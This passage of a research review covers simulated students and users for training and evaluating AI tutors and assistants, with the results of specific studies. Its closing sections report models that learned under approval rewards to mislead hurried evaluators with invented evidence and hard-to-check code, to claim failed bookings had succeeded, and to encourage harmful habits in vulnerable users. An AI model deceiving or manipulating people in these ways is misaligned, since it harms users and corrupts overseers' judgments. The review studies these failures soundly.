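| Trained against GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained against StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Much of this lead may come from two extra scores in the StudentSim reward rather than from the better simulator. One penalized false descriptions of the board, and the other rewarded following the intended teaching style. The GPT-5.4 reward had neither. The biggest improvements were in factual accuracy and fit to the student, which the extra scores target. Yang and colleagues argue that the scores belong to the simulator because they are computed from its internal activity, which a closed model like GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. Access to that activity is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that training against a more faithful simulated student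 produces a better tutor. The lead in teaching quality over the tutor trained against GPT-5.4 was only 0.23 points.

The chess players rated the guidance as experts. No learners used the tutor, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's chess improved.

### Predicting what students do with feedback

Programming courses provide better evidence of how students react to help, because students resubmit their code after each piece of feedback. In *PARASTUDENT*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) used records from an introductory course at Berkeley, where an AI tutor commented on code that failed any test. They fine-tuned models on 6,911 submissions from one semester to predict a student's next attempt from the earlier attempts and the tutor's comments. They then tested the models on students from another semester.

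On problems absent from the training data, GPT-5 predicted code that was much better than what the students wrote. The share of tests its code passed differed from the real student's by an average of 58 percentage points, compared with 27 to 29 points for the fine-tuned models. Real students typically improved slowly and then passed every test on the last attempt, while the prompted models started with high pass rates.

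The researchers also tested whether a simulator could predict which students would apply feedback correctly. For each tutor comment, an LLM judge decided whether the student's next edit used the comment and whether it did so successfully. The researchers calculated the probability that a simulator would score a student with above-median success higher than one at or below the median. The best fine-tuned model reached about 0.80, while the prompted models scored between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. The gap was much smaller for predicting whether students used the feedback at all, at 0.80 against 0.76 to 0.77. Prompted models seem to predict which comments will lead to an edit, but not how often a novice will get the edit wrong.

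Comparing how simulated and real students respond to help is a better test of the simulator than checking whether it eventually reaches the right answer. Niousha and colleagues propose using the simulator to flag feedback that instructors should review before students see it, but they did not train a tutor. A tutor trained against the simulator might still find comments that work only on the simulator.

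### Giving the simulator an explicit state of knowledge

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to control what the simulated student knows. The system breaks each math problem into pieces of knowledge, records which pieces depend on others, and, as in knowledge tracing, tracks which ones the student has mastered. It also gives the student five traits, such as perseverance and attention. One step uses this information to plan the student's behavior, and another writes the student's next message in the conversation.

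Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the simulator much more realistic than two earlier ones, at 4.46 out of 5 compared with 3.88 and 3.49. Human experts found less of a difference. When asked whether a message came from a real student or a simulator, they were right 61.8% of the time for the new simulator and 63.3% and 65.3% for the earlier ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The messages came from 1,000 tutoring contexts, so the gap between 61.8% and 63.3% could easily be chance.

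Chang and colleagues trained a tutor with 30 billion parameters to talk to this student. A judge model scored the conversations on eight qualities, including accuracy, leakage and emotional support. RL raised the scores but lengthened the average conversation from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, much as learned listeners had led to longer descriptions. A length penalty reduced the average to 6.9.

The finished tutor beat its starting model by 11 to 15 points with each of three simulated students, so it hadn't merely adapted to one simulator. But the scores came from the same judge model that had supplied the reward. Experienced teachers also compared the systems without knowing which was which, and their judgments are more convincing. Counting ties as half, they preferred the new tutor to the starting model 66% of the time. They preferred it to GPT-5.1 43% of the time and to Gemini 3 Flash 41% of the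 time, when those two models had received only a prompt telling them to teach by asking questions. Chang and colleagues did not test the tutor on real students.

### How often researchers measure learning

Studies in this field often lack tests with students. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of conversational tutors based on language models. Seventy-seven assessed the quality of the teaching, often through expert ratings or LLM judges. Only ten measured learning in people, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

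Some of the 88 studied only a simulator or a way of scoring tutors, so they were not meant to show that students learn. A fairer count includes only the 34 that reported some result beyond the quality of the tutor's messages, such as whether a student completed the task. Of these, ten measured human learning.

Several studies that did measure learning reported successes. Adak and colleagues conclude that tutors based on language models can teach if the help is well structured and students engage with it. They also describe a tutor that made studying more engaging but had no significant short-term advantage over reading. Students who had long-term access to Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, did not automatically have substantial tutoring conversations with it. Training against a simulated student can't reveal this problem, because a simulated student always replies.

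### A five-month trial in Taipei

The best evidence that a model of a student can help real students comes from Chung and colleagues. They randomly assigned high school students in a five-month Python course to get either a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard, or problems that an algorithm chose for each student. Both groups had the same lessons and the same AI chatbot, which avoided giving away answers. At the end, 770 students from ten schools took a written exam without devices.

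The algorithm's model of the student is closer to knowledge tracing than to a simulated conversation. It represents a student's skill in a topic with three numbers: the starting level, the highest level the student could reach, and the speed of learning. The researchers set the model's other parameters using data from a pilot course. After each problem, the system updates its estimates from the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot, both judged by a language model. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems and assigns the first problem of the sequence with the best predicted result.

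Students with personalized sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28), which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues equate this with six to nine months of schooling, but such conversions vary a lot between school systems. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

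The two groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalized group spent more time on them and had more productive conversations with the chatbot. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all the gain to this extra engagement. They caution that engagement was not randomly assigned, so something else could explain its link with exam scores.

Several features of the system probably made errors in its student model less harmful. It could choose only among four difficulty levels and had to give every student a minimum number of the harder problems, so it had little room to find a strategy that worked only on simulated students. It also corrected its estimates after every problem a real student solved. A tutor trained in conversation with a fixed simulator has far more freedom in what it writes and gets no such correction during training. Both groups used the same chatbot, so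 the trial doesn't show whether training the chatbot itself against simulated students would help real ones learn.

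## Simulated users used to train and test assistants

People rarely tell an assistant everything it needs to know in their first message. Someone who wants help with a blog post may not mention who will read it, and may only realize what tone they want after seeing a draft. Developers often train assistants to handle this by having a second language model play the user, as they do with simulated students. But with general assistants, researchers have also tested the trained models with people.

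Most simulated users are role-played by a general language model prompted to act as a user with a certain goal. Other simulators are fine-tuned on records of real conversations to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. Role-playing is simpler and needs no human data.

### Rewarding a reply for the conversation that follows

Training on human preferences usually scores one reply at a time. A reply that looks complete tends to beat a question, even if the question would have led to a better result. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, instead rewarded each reply according to how the rest of the conversation might go. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to help with documents, code and math problems. To score a reply, they had GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation with the assistant for a few turns. The reward was the expected value, over such continuations,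 of

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement.

Task success compares the final result with a reference, such as a real article or a set of tests for the code. The second term is a penalty for the text that the user has to read and write, weighted by λ. An LLM judge rates engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one immediately, but its code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences. A judge rated the immediate code the more helpful of the two replies, but the questions did better in the simulated continuations because the answers led to code that passed every test.

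In tests with simulated users, the best-performing trained versions solved 14.0% of coding problems and 16.5% of math problems. The untrained model solved 11.0% and 12.5% when prompted to ask questions. The engagement score for document writing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but engagement was part of the reward.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the trained model, the untrained one, or the untrained one with the prompt to ask questions. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. They also finished 10.4% sooner. The paper's headline figure, a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, is the difference between the two percentages in points. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the percentages imply groups of only about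 60 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 35 points.

The trained model may also ask too many questions. After training, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions in a separate test, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One participant complained that it had asked for information they had already given. A role-played user will answer almost any question without getting annoyed, so training may have understated how much questions bother people.

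### The same training with different simulated users

Wu and colleagues used only one kind of simulated user, so their study can't show how much the choice of simulator matters. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) varied the simulator and kept the starting assistant, the judges and the training algorithm the same.

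The assistant was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and the main simulators all used a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with OpenAI models. In each simulated conversation, the simulator, but not the assistant, received a short summary of what a real person had wanted. After at most five exchanges, two LLM judges that were given the goal scored the conversation, and their average score was the reward. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

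For the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from that reply. Suh and colleagues used this test to compare three assistants: the untrained one, one trained against the simplest role-played simulator and one trained against the fine-tuned simulator.

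The table also includes two automatic tests. The judges' scores, out of 100, come from new conversations with the simplest role-played user and with a second fine-tuned user, which was trained on a later set of chats and not used to train the assistants. In WildBench, an assistant writes the last reply in 1,024 real conversations, and three different LLM judges check the reply against a list of requirements.

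| Simulator used in training | Score with role-played user | Score with new fine-tuned user | WildBench requirements met | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 61.1 | 51.1% | – |
| Role-played throughout | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-played after a real first message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 56.6% | not tested |
| The same, with personas | 87.6 | 76.8 | 57.7% | not tested |
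| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 82.8 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

Training against the simplest role-played user raised the judges' score by 20 points, but people chose the trained assistant over the untrained one only 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9). That is close to chance, though a small improvement is possible. Training against the fine-tuned simulator produced an assistant that people preferred to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (54.3 to 61.8) and to the one trained against the role-played user 57.3% of the time (53.4 to 61.1).

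The two trained assistants scored almost 10 points apart with the new fine-tuned user, but 88.5 and 88.7 with the simplest role-played user, so a developer who tested only with that role-played user would have missed the difference. Suh and colleagues attribute the gap to the role-played users' orderly, cooperative messages, which prepare an assistant for only a narrow range of conversations. In a related comparison, the advantage of training against the fine-tuned simulator grew with each turn when the test user was fine-tuned, but stayed about the same when the test user was role-played.

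The benefit also depended on the task. In creative writing on WildBench, the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator scored 12.9 percentage points higher on requirements met than the one trained against the simplest role-played user. The two did not differ significantly in math and coding, which depend more on solving the problem than on responding to the user. The human test included only writing tasks.

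### Two proxies in one reward

Besides the simulated user, this training used LLM judges as proxies for people's opinions of the conversation. An assistant rewarded for the simulated user's approval could learn to manipulate that user. With separate judges, it could still learn to write what the judges like.

The results suggest that this happened to some extent. The assistant that people found no better than the untrained one still gained 12 points with the new fine-tuned user. It hadn't trained with that user, so familiarity can't explain the gain. The judges might, since the same two judges supplied both the training reward and these scores. People who preferred this assistant often praised its thoroughness and polish, while others found it stiff and too full of bullet points. Testing with unfamiliar simulators ranked the two trained assistants correctly but overstated how much the weaker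 one had improved.

Both assistants trained with the same judges, so the judges are unlikely to be the reason people preferred one to the other. But the judges limit how much a better simulator can help. Even with a perfectly realistic simulated user, training would produce a flawed assistant if the judges rewarded the wrong replies.

The reward may also help explain why CollabLLM improved results for people despite using a role-played user. Suh and colleagues borrowed much of their design from CollabLLM, including the simulator's prompt and the kinds of writing task. But CollabLLM's reward also compared the finished work with a real article or a known solution and penalized length, neither of which depends on a judge's taste. The studies also differed in the size of the assistant, the model playing the user and how people gave their ratings, so the reward is only one possible explanation.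 CollabLLM shows that training with a role-played user can help, but not whether a fine-tuned one would have helped more.

### First messages, personas and simulator size

The human comparison changed two things at once, because the fine-tuned simulator also started from a real first message, while the simplest role-played simulator invented one. Real first messages alone account for 3.0 points of the fine-tuned simulator's 7.9-point lead on WildBench. Adding personas, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors, accounts for another 1.1 points. Neither explains the remaining 3.8 points. A developer who can't fine-tune a simulator could therefore get part of the benefit by collecting real opening requests.

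The evidence for personas is weaker than the paper suggests. In direct comparisons on WildBench, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them only 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

Suh and colleagues also report that larger models make better fine-tuned simulators but not better role-played ones. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of WildBench's requirements. With role-played simulators, the figures were 57.7% for the older 14-billion-parameter model, and 57.5% and 59.2% for the newer Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

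The contrast is less sharp in direct comparisons. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters gave a win rate of 56.8% for the fine-tuned simulators and 53.3% for the Qwen3 role-played ones, and even 53.3% is above 50% by slightly more than its margin of error. Going from 7 to 14 billion made no significant difference for the fine-tuned simulators. It is safer to conclude that size helped the fine-tuned simulators more. Training against even the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced an assistant that met more requirements than any trained against a role-played user.

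These margins of error cover the choice of test conversations but not chance differences between training runs, because the researchers ran each combination of assistant and simulator only once. When they repeated the main WildBench comparison with an assistant half the size, the simulators ranked in the same order, so the overall pattern is probably not due to luck.

Much of the gain may not require simulated conversations. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies in real WildChat conversations. It met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements and was about level in direct comparisons with the best assistant, which was trained against the fine-tuned simulator. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies in existing conversations. When the two assistants held whole conversations with five different simulators,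 the simulator-trained one scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. That is a modest gain for the extra computation, although people did not compare these two assistants.

### When people play the customer

Researchers can also evaluate a simulator by comparing it with people doing the same job. τ-bench tests customer service assistants that use a company's database and must follow its rules, while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. The assistant was always GPT-5.2.

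They combined the results into an index from 0 to 100:

(style + information + clarification + reaction + 100(1 − outcome error) + 100(1 − rating error)) / 6.

The first four scores describe how the customer writes, gives information, asks or answers questions, and reacts when things go wrong. Outcome error measures how much the assistant's success rate with the simulator differs from its rate with people, across tasks of different difficulty. Rating error compares the simulator's ratings of the assistant with people's ratings.

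Each behavior score averages several comparisons. If a simulator does something at rate M and people do it at rate H, the comparison scores 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H). People wrote messages of three words or fewer in 29.0% of turns and GPT-4o in 1.0%, which scores 200 × 1.0 / 30.0 = 6.7. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns and people in 15.3%, which scores 48.

The most humanlike simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so that is a more realistic ceiling than 100. More capable models were not reliably more humanlike. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller and weaker Qwen2.5 7B scored 69.5.

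A request to return an air purifier shows the typical difference between real and simulated users. The assistant asked for a name, postal code and order number. The person typed only a name and postal code, then answered "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

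These differences usually made the assistant look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers also gave more favorable ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's resemblance to a human service agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length.

τ-bench's automatic check of success is another imperfect proxy. It looks for an exact final state in the database, and people judged 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures to be successes. A developer who trained against the benchmark could therefore have a poor stand-in for the customer and a poor measure of the result at the same time.

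Telling a simulator how people behave did not fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, politeness fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human data used for comparison also has limits. Participants were paid to play customers with invented problems, and people trying to recover their own money may be less patient. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to reject participants who hadn't followed instructions well enough, which may have removed some realistic confusion.

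### Errors by task and dialect

An average success rate can hide that a simulator underestimates an assistant's success on some tasks and overestimates it on others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the assistant had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0% of them.

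Part of this pattern probably comes from the sorting. If the assistant's true success rate on a task with the simulator is 20%, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row. Some tasks may therefore have landed in the hardest level by chance, and the assistant would have succeeded more often on a second try even with the same simulator. This is the regression effect from the leaflet example. Each level also had only three tasks, so one odd task could change the result considerably.

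The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though this age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Because the two groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't establish that dialect caused the difference.

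Seshadri and colleagues measured the simulator's error as the average difference, across the six levels, between simulated and human success rates. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This partly repeats the first result, because the simulated success rate averages 50% for everyone, so a group that succeeds 39.4% of the time must have an error of about 10 points or more. Even so, a developer who relied on the simulator would not learn that the assistant served one group much worse.

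Conversations with real and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, but 40% of those with the simulator. People misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. An assistant trained with simulated customers would get less practice at noticing such mistakes.

Asking the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points and for Indian participants by 6.2, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. It also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, although some of them would have moved anyway if five random runs had been repeated.

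### Predicting which assistants people rate highly

The most favorable evidence for role-played simulators comes from using them to rank finished assistants. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked on math problems or documents with one of nine assistants and rated the assistant afterward. GPT-4o then played the users, and an LLM judge rated the assistants from the simulated conversations.

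With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for math and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also had a profile of the user. Profiles included details such as typical message length, how the person gave feedback and, for documents, what they wanted from the text. In math, profiles also cut the simulator's average message from 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for people. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than $5 for one with a person.

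These correlations come from 27 averages, one per assistant at each difficulty level or for each document type, so they don't show that the simulator can predict one person's rating. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.89. In document writing, people rated all but two weak assistants about equally, so a simulator could do fairly well by recognizing those two.

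The profiles also gave the simulator an advantage that it wouldn't have with a new product. Dou and colleagues extracted them from the same human conversations whose ratings they were trying to predict, so a user's feedback style, for example, may partly reflect how good the assistant was. They later ranked 18 assistants using a fixed set of profiles, but they had no human ratings for most of those assistants.

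The experiment helps separate the simulator's errors from the judge's. When the judge read the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for math and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the real users with the best GPT-4o-based simulated ones lowered these correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. Most of the disagreement in math was therefore present before any simulation, while the simulated users added much more in document writing.

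A correlation of 0.7 can be useful for choosing which assistants to test with people. It is weaker support for training against the simulator, because none of the nine assistants had been trained that way and so none could have learned the simulator's weaknesses.

### Whether a realistic simulator is also a useful one

Suh and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues'. In Suh and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned simulator that produced the better assistant followed the recipe of UserLM, an earlier model trained on the user's side of WildChat conversations. The simulator's design also drew on Google's *ConvApparel* (2026), a dataset and method for checking simulated users of recommendation systems. But UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the role-played simulators and 7.5 points below an untuned Qwen2.5 7B with an ordinary role-playing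 prompt.

Size doesn't explain this, because Suh and colleagues' smallest fine-tuned simulator had 7 billion parameters and still trained a good assistant. The index also includes ratings, which a simulator doesn't need to supply when separate judges give the reward, but that doesn't explain it either. Without the ratings, UserLM-8B would score 60.9.

Much of the conflict probably comes from differences between the tasks. UserLM learned to continue casual chats from a one-sentence goal, while a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions with names, order numbers and conditions about what to accept. UserLM-8B gave almost twice as many identifying details per turn as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the specialized simulators' low success rates to difficulty following instructions, and Suh and colleagues expect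 their own simulator to struggle on τ-bench for the same reason. The score of 62.0 is therefore weak evidence of how humanlike such a model is in an ordinary chat.

Suh and colleagues separately measured how realistic the simulators were. They gave each simulator a real conversation up to some point and compared its next message with what the person had written. The fine-tuned simulator was closer to people on six of nine measures, including message length, meaning, typing errors and when to end the conversation, which role-played users almost never did. There was no clear winner on the other three. In the setting where the fine-tuned simulator was more useful, it was also more realistic in most respects.

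Making a simulator more humanlike doesn't always make it more useful, because many human habits don't affect what an assistant has to learn. On the 50 tasks used to test the new prompt, GPT-5-mini originally put dashes in 59% of its messages, compared with 1.7% for people. Matching people on this one habit would raise its index by about 2 points, more than the 1.3 points that separate the two highest-scoring simulators, but would hardly change the training. Realism matters much more when a user leaves out an order number, because the assistant then has to ask for it. Among Suh and colleagues' measures, message length and the decision to stop roughly tracked how good the trained assistant was, but word length and capitalization did not.

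A simulator could also be useful without being very realistic. Engineers who train robots in simulation often vary the friction and appearance of objects at random, so that real conditions are likely to fall within the range the robot has trained on. An assistant might similarly benefit from training with a wide range of difficult simulated users, even if the mix doesn't match the real population.

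Conversely, a realistic simulator can become less useful as the assistant trains with it. The fine-tuned simulator learned from people's responses to older OpenAI models, and training can lead the new assistant to write replies unlike any in the simulator's data. The same can happen with a reward model. A likeness score measured before training can't detect this change. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulations partway through real conversations and continuing them for only a few turns, or retraining the simulator on people's conversations with the new assistant.

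Testing the two properties together would require simulators built for the same job. A developer could fine-tune a simulator on real customer service conversations, train one assistant against it and another against DeepSeek-V3.1, and give both to customers. If the simulator with the lower index produced the better assistant, developers would have a strong reason not to choose simulators by likeness alone.

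## Training on predicted approval

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would reproduce people's mistakes. If a shopper would believe a false claim about a television, an accurate model of that shopper will rate the claim as highly as the shopper would, so an assistant trained on those ratings is rewarded for making it. The same problem affects any proxy that predicts a person's verdict, including the reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chat assistants.

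The error in such a reward has two parts:

predicted verdict − true quality = (predicted verdict − actual verdict) + (actual verdict − true quality).

The first difference on the right is the model's error about the person, and the second is the person's error about the output. Suppose an answer deserves 0.4 out of 1, a hurried reader would give it 0.7, and the reward model predicts 0.9. More data on hurried readers might bring the prediction down to 0.7, but the answer would still score 0.3 too high. The overoptimization curve that Gao and colleagues measured reflects only the first error.

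To tell the two errors apart, a developer has to measure people's approval and the quality of the work separately. If the reward rises during training but people's approval doesn't, the model of the person is wrong. If approval rises too but quality doesn't, people are approving of the work more even though it is no better.

### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took both measurements in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models had only 7 billion parameters, so the scores are of historical interest. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 15 minutes of reading. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of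 34 per problem.

The researchers trained against three rewards. Two were reward models for question answering. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they studied how people check programs. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This crude rule predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. The correlation between a person's verdict and true correctness was only 0.49.

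For the human test, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Reward | Change in approval | Mistaken judgments | Wrong outputs accepted |
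|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the increase.

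After the model was trained with the first reward, evaluators misjudged its answers more than half the time. Approval rose by 6.0 points and mistakes by 15.6 points. If correctness stayed exactly the same, accepted wrong answers grew by (15.6 + 6.0)/2 = 10.8% of all answers, while accepted right answers shrank by (15.6 − 6.0)/2 = 4.8%. Evaluators therefore approved more answers overall but rejected more of the right ones. By the same calculation, essentially all of the extra approval in programming went to wrong programs.

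Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting. The programming result is the least statistically certain (p = 0.049) because only ten people took part.

The trained model's wrong outputs were harder to catch. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs had more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for that problem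 passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let evaluators find the error. Unlike the sneaky prover in the mathematics experiments, this model was not told to mislead anyone.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the same problems. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the approval rewards, which suggests that the choice of reward, rather than RL in general, made the errors persuasive. In programming, people's confidence also became a better guide to whether their judgments were right. In question answering, the reward depended only on the answer, as in the mathematics experiments, and the arguments were so unconvincing that people often answered "unsure".

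### The missing text

A later check of the code cast doubt on the question-answering half of the study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the model being trained received at most the first 482 tokens of each passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage.

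A model that can't work out the answer can raise its reward only by arguing better, and a reward model that isn't given the passage can't penalize invented evidence. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was a major obstacle to learning the right answers.

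Chandna and colleagues say that reward exploitation had disappeared even in this last run, because accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. That definition of exploitation is narrow, because a rising reward with accuracy stuck near chance is close to what Wen and colleagues originally reported.

The original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. This is a reasonable defense of the reward model, since nobody reads 5,000 tokens in three minutes, but a weaker defense of hiding the text from the model that has to answer. The original paper mentions neither decision. The evaluators could at least search the passage for a quotation, and the reward model couldn't, so it was a poor model of them. The experiment therefore combined an inaccurate proxy with people who were easy to fool.

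Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human test for the corrected run, so it isn't known how often people would be fooled. The trained model was still wrong on 28% of the questions, and its arguments for those answers could be very persuasive. If people accepted 70% of the wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment, accepted wrong answers would make up 0.28 × 0.70 = 20% of all answers, compared with about 35% when half the answers are wrong. Before training, the share was about 0.5 × 0.467 = 23%. On these assumptions, readers would be no worse off overall than before training, although they would be more likely to accept each wrong answer.

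The criticism of the programming task is milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings, and a limit of 384 tokens on the model's output may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so the effect of these limits is unknown. The reward had all the information it needed to imitate the evaluators. The programming task is therefore better evidence that training against an accurate model of hurried people can produce work that fools them, though this evidence comes from only ten students.

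### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish paid annotators, who supply the ratings for most RLHF, from users, who rate replies about their own lives and may want to hear something harmful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied such users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training, on the ratings of simulated users.

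A language model took the user's perspective and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was

Σ r × p(r), summed over the ratings r from 1 to 10,

where p(r) is the probability the simulator gave to rating r. After each round of conversations, training treated the highest-scoring sixteenth as if users had clicked "thumbs up" and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as if they had clicked "thumbs down".

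In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit that tempted them, such as gambling or theft. In others, they asked whether to try something risky, asked political questions, or asked the assistant to book a ticket. The booking software always failed, but users couldn't see that.

When all the users gave exploitable ratings, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged the habits, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave low ratings when it reported the errors. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

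Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of vulnerable and other users. The vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and their simulated ratings favored encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

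A small calculation shows why so few users can be enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 6, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If a fraction p of users is vulnerable, encouraging everyone instead of giving sound advice changes the average rating by 3p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds two-thirds. But a model that can recognize vulnerable users can encourage only them, which raises the average rating by 3p, however small p is.

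The method of selecting conversations for training could strengthen the effect. If the positive examples were the highest-scoring sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations pooled across all users, a vulnerable 2% of users who gave very high ratings could supply almost a third of them.

The model could identify gullible users without being told who they were. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, their profiles differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to use that difference. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the model had to learn about the user during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

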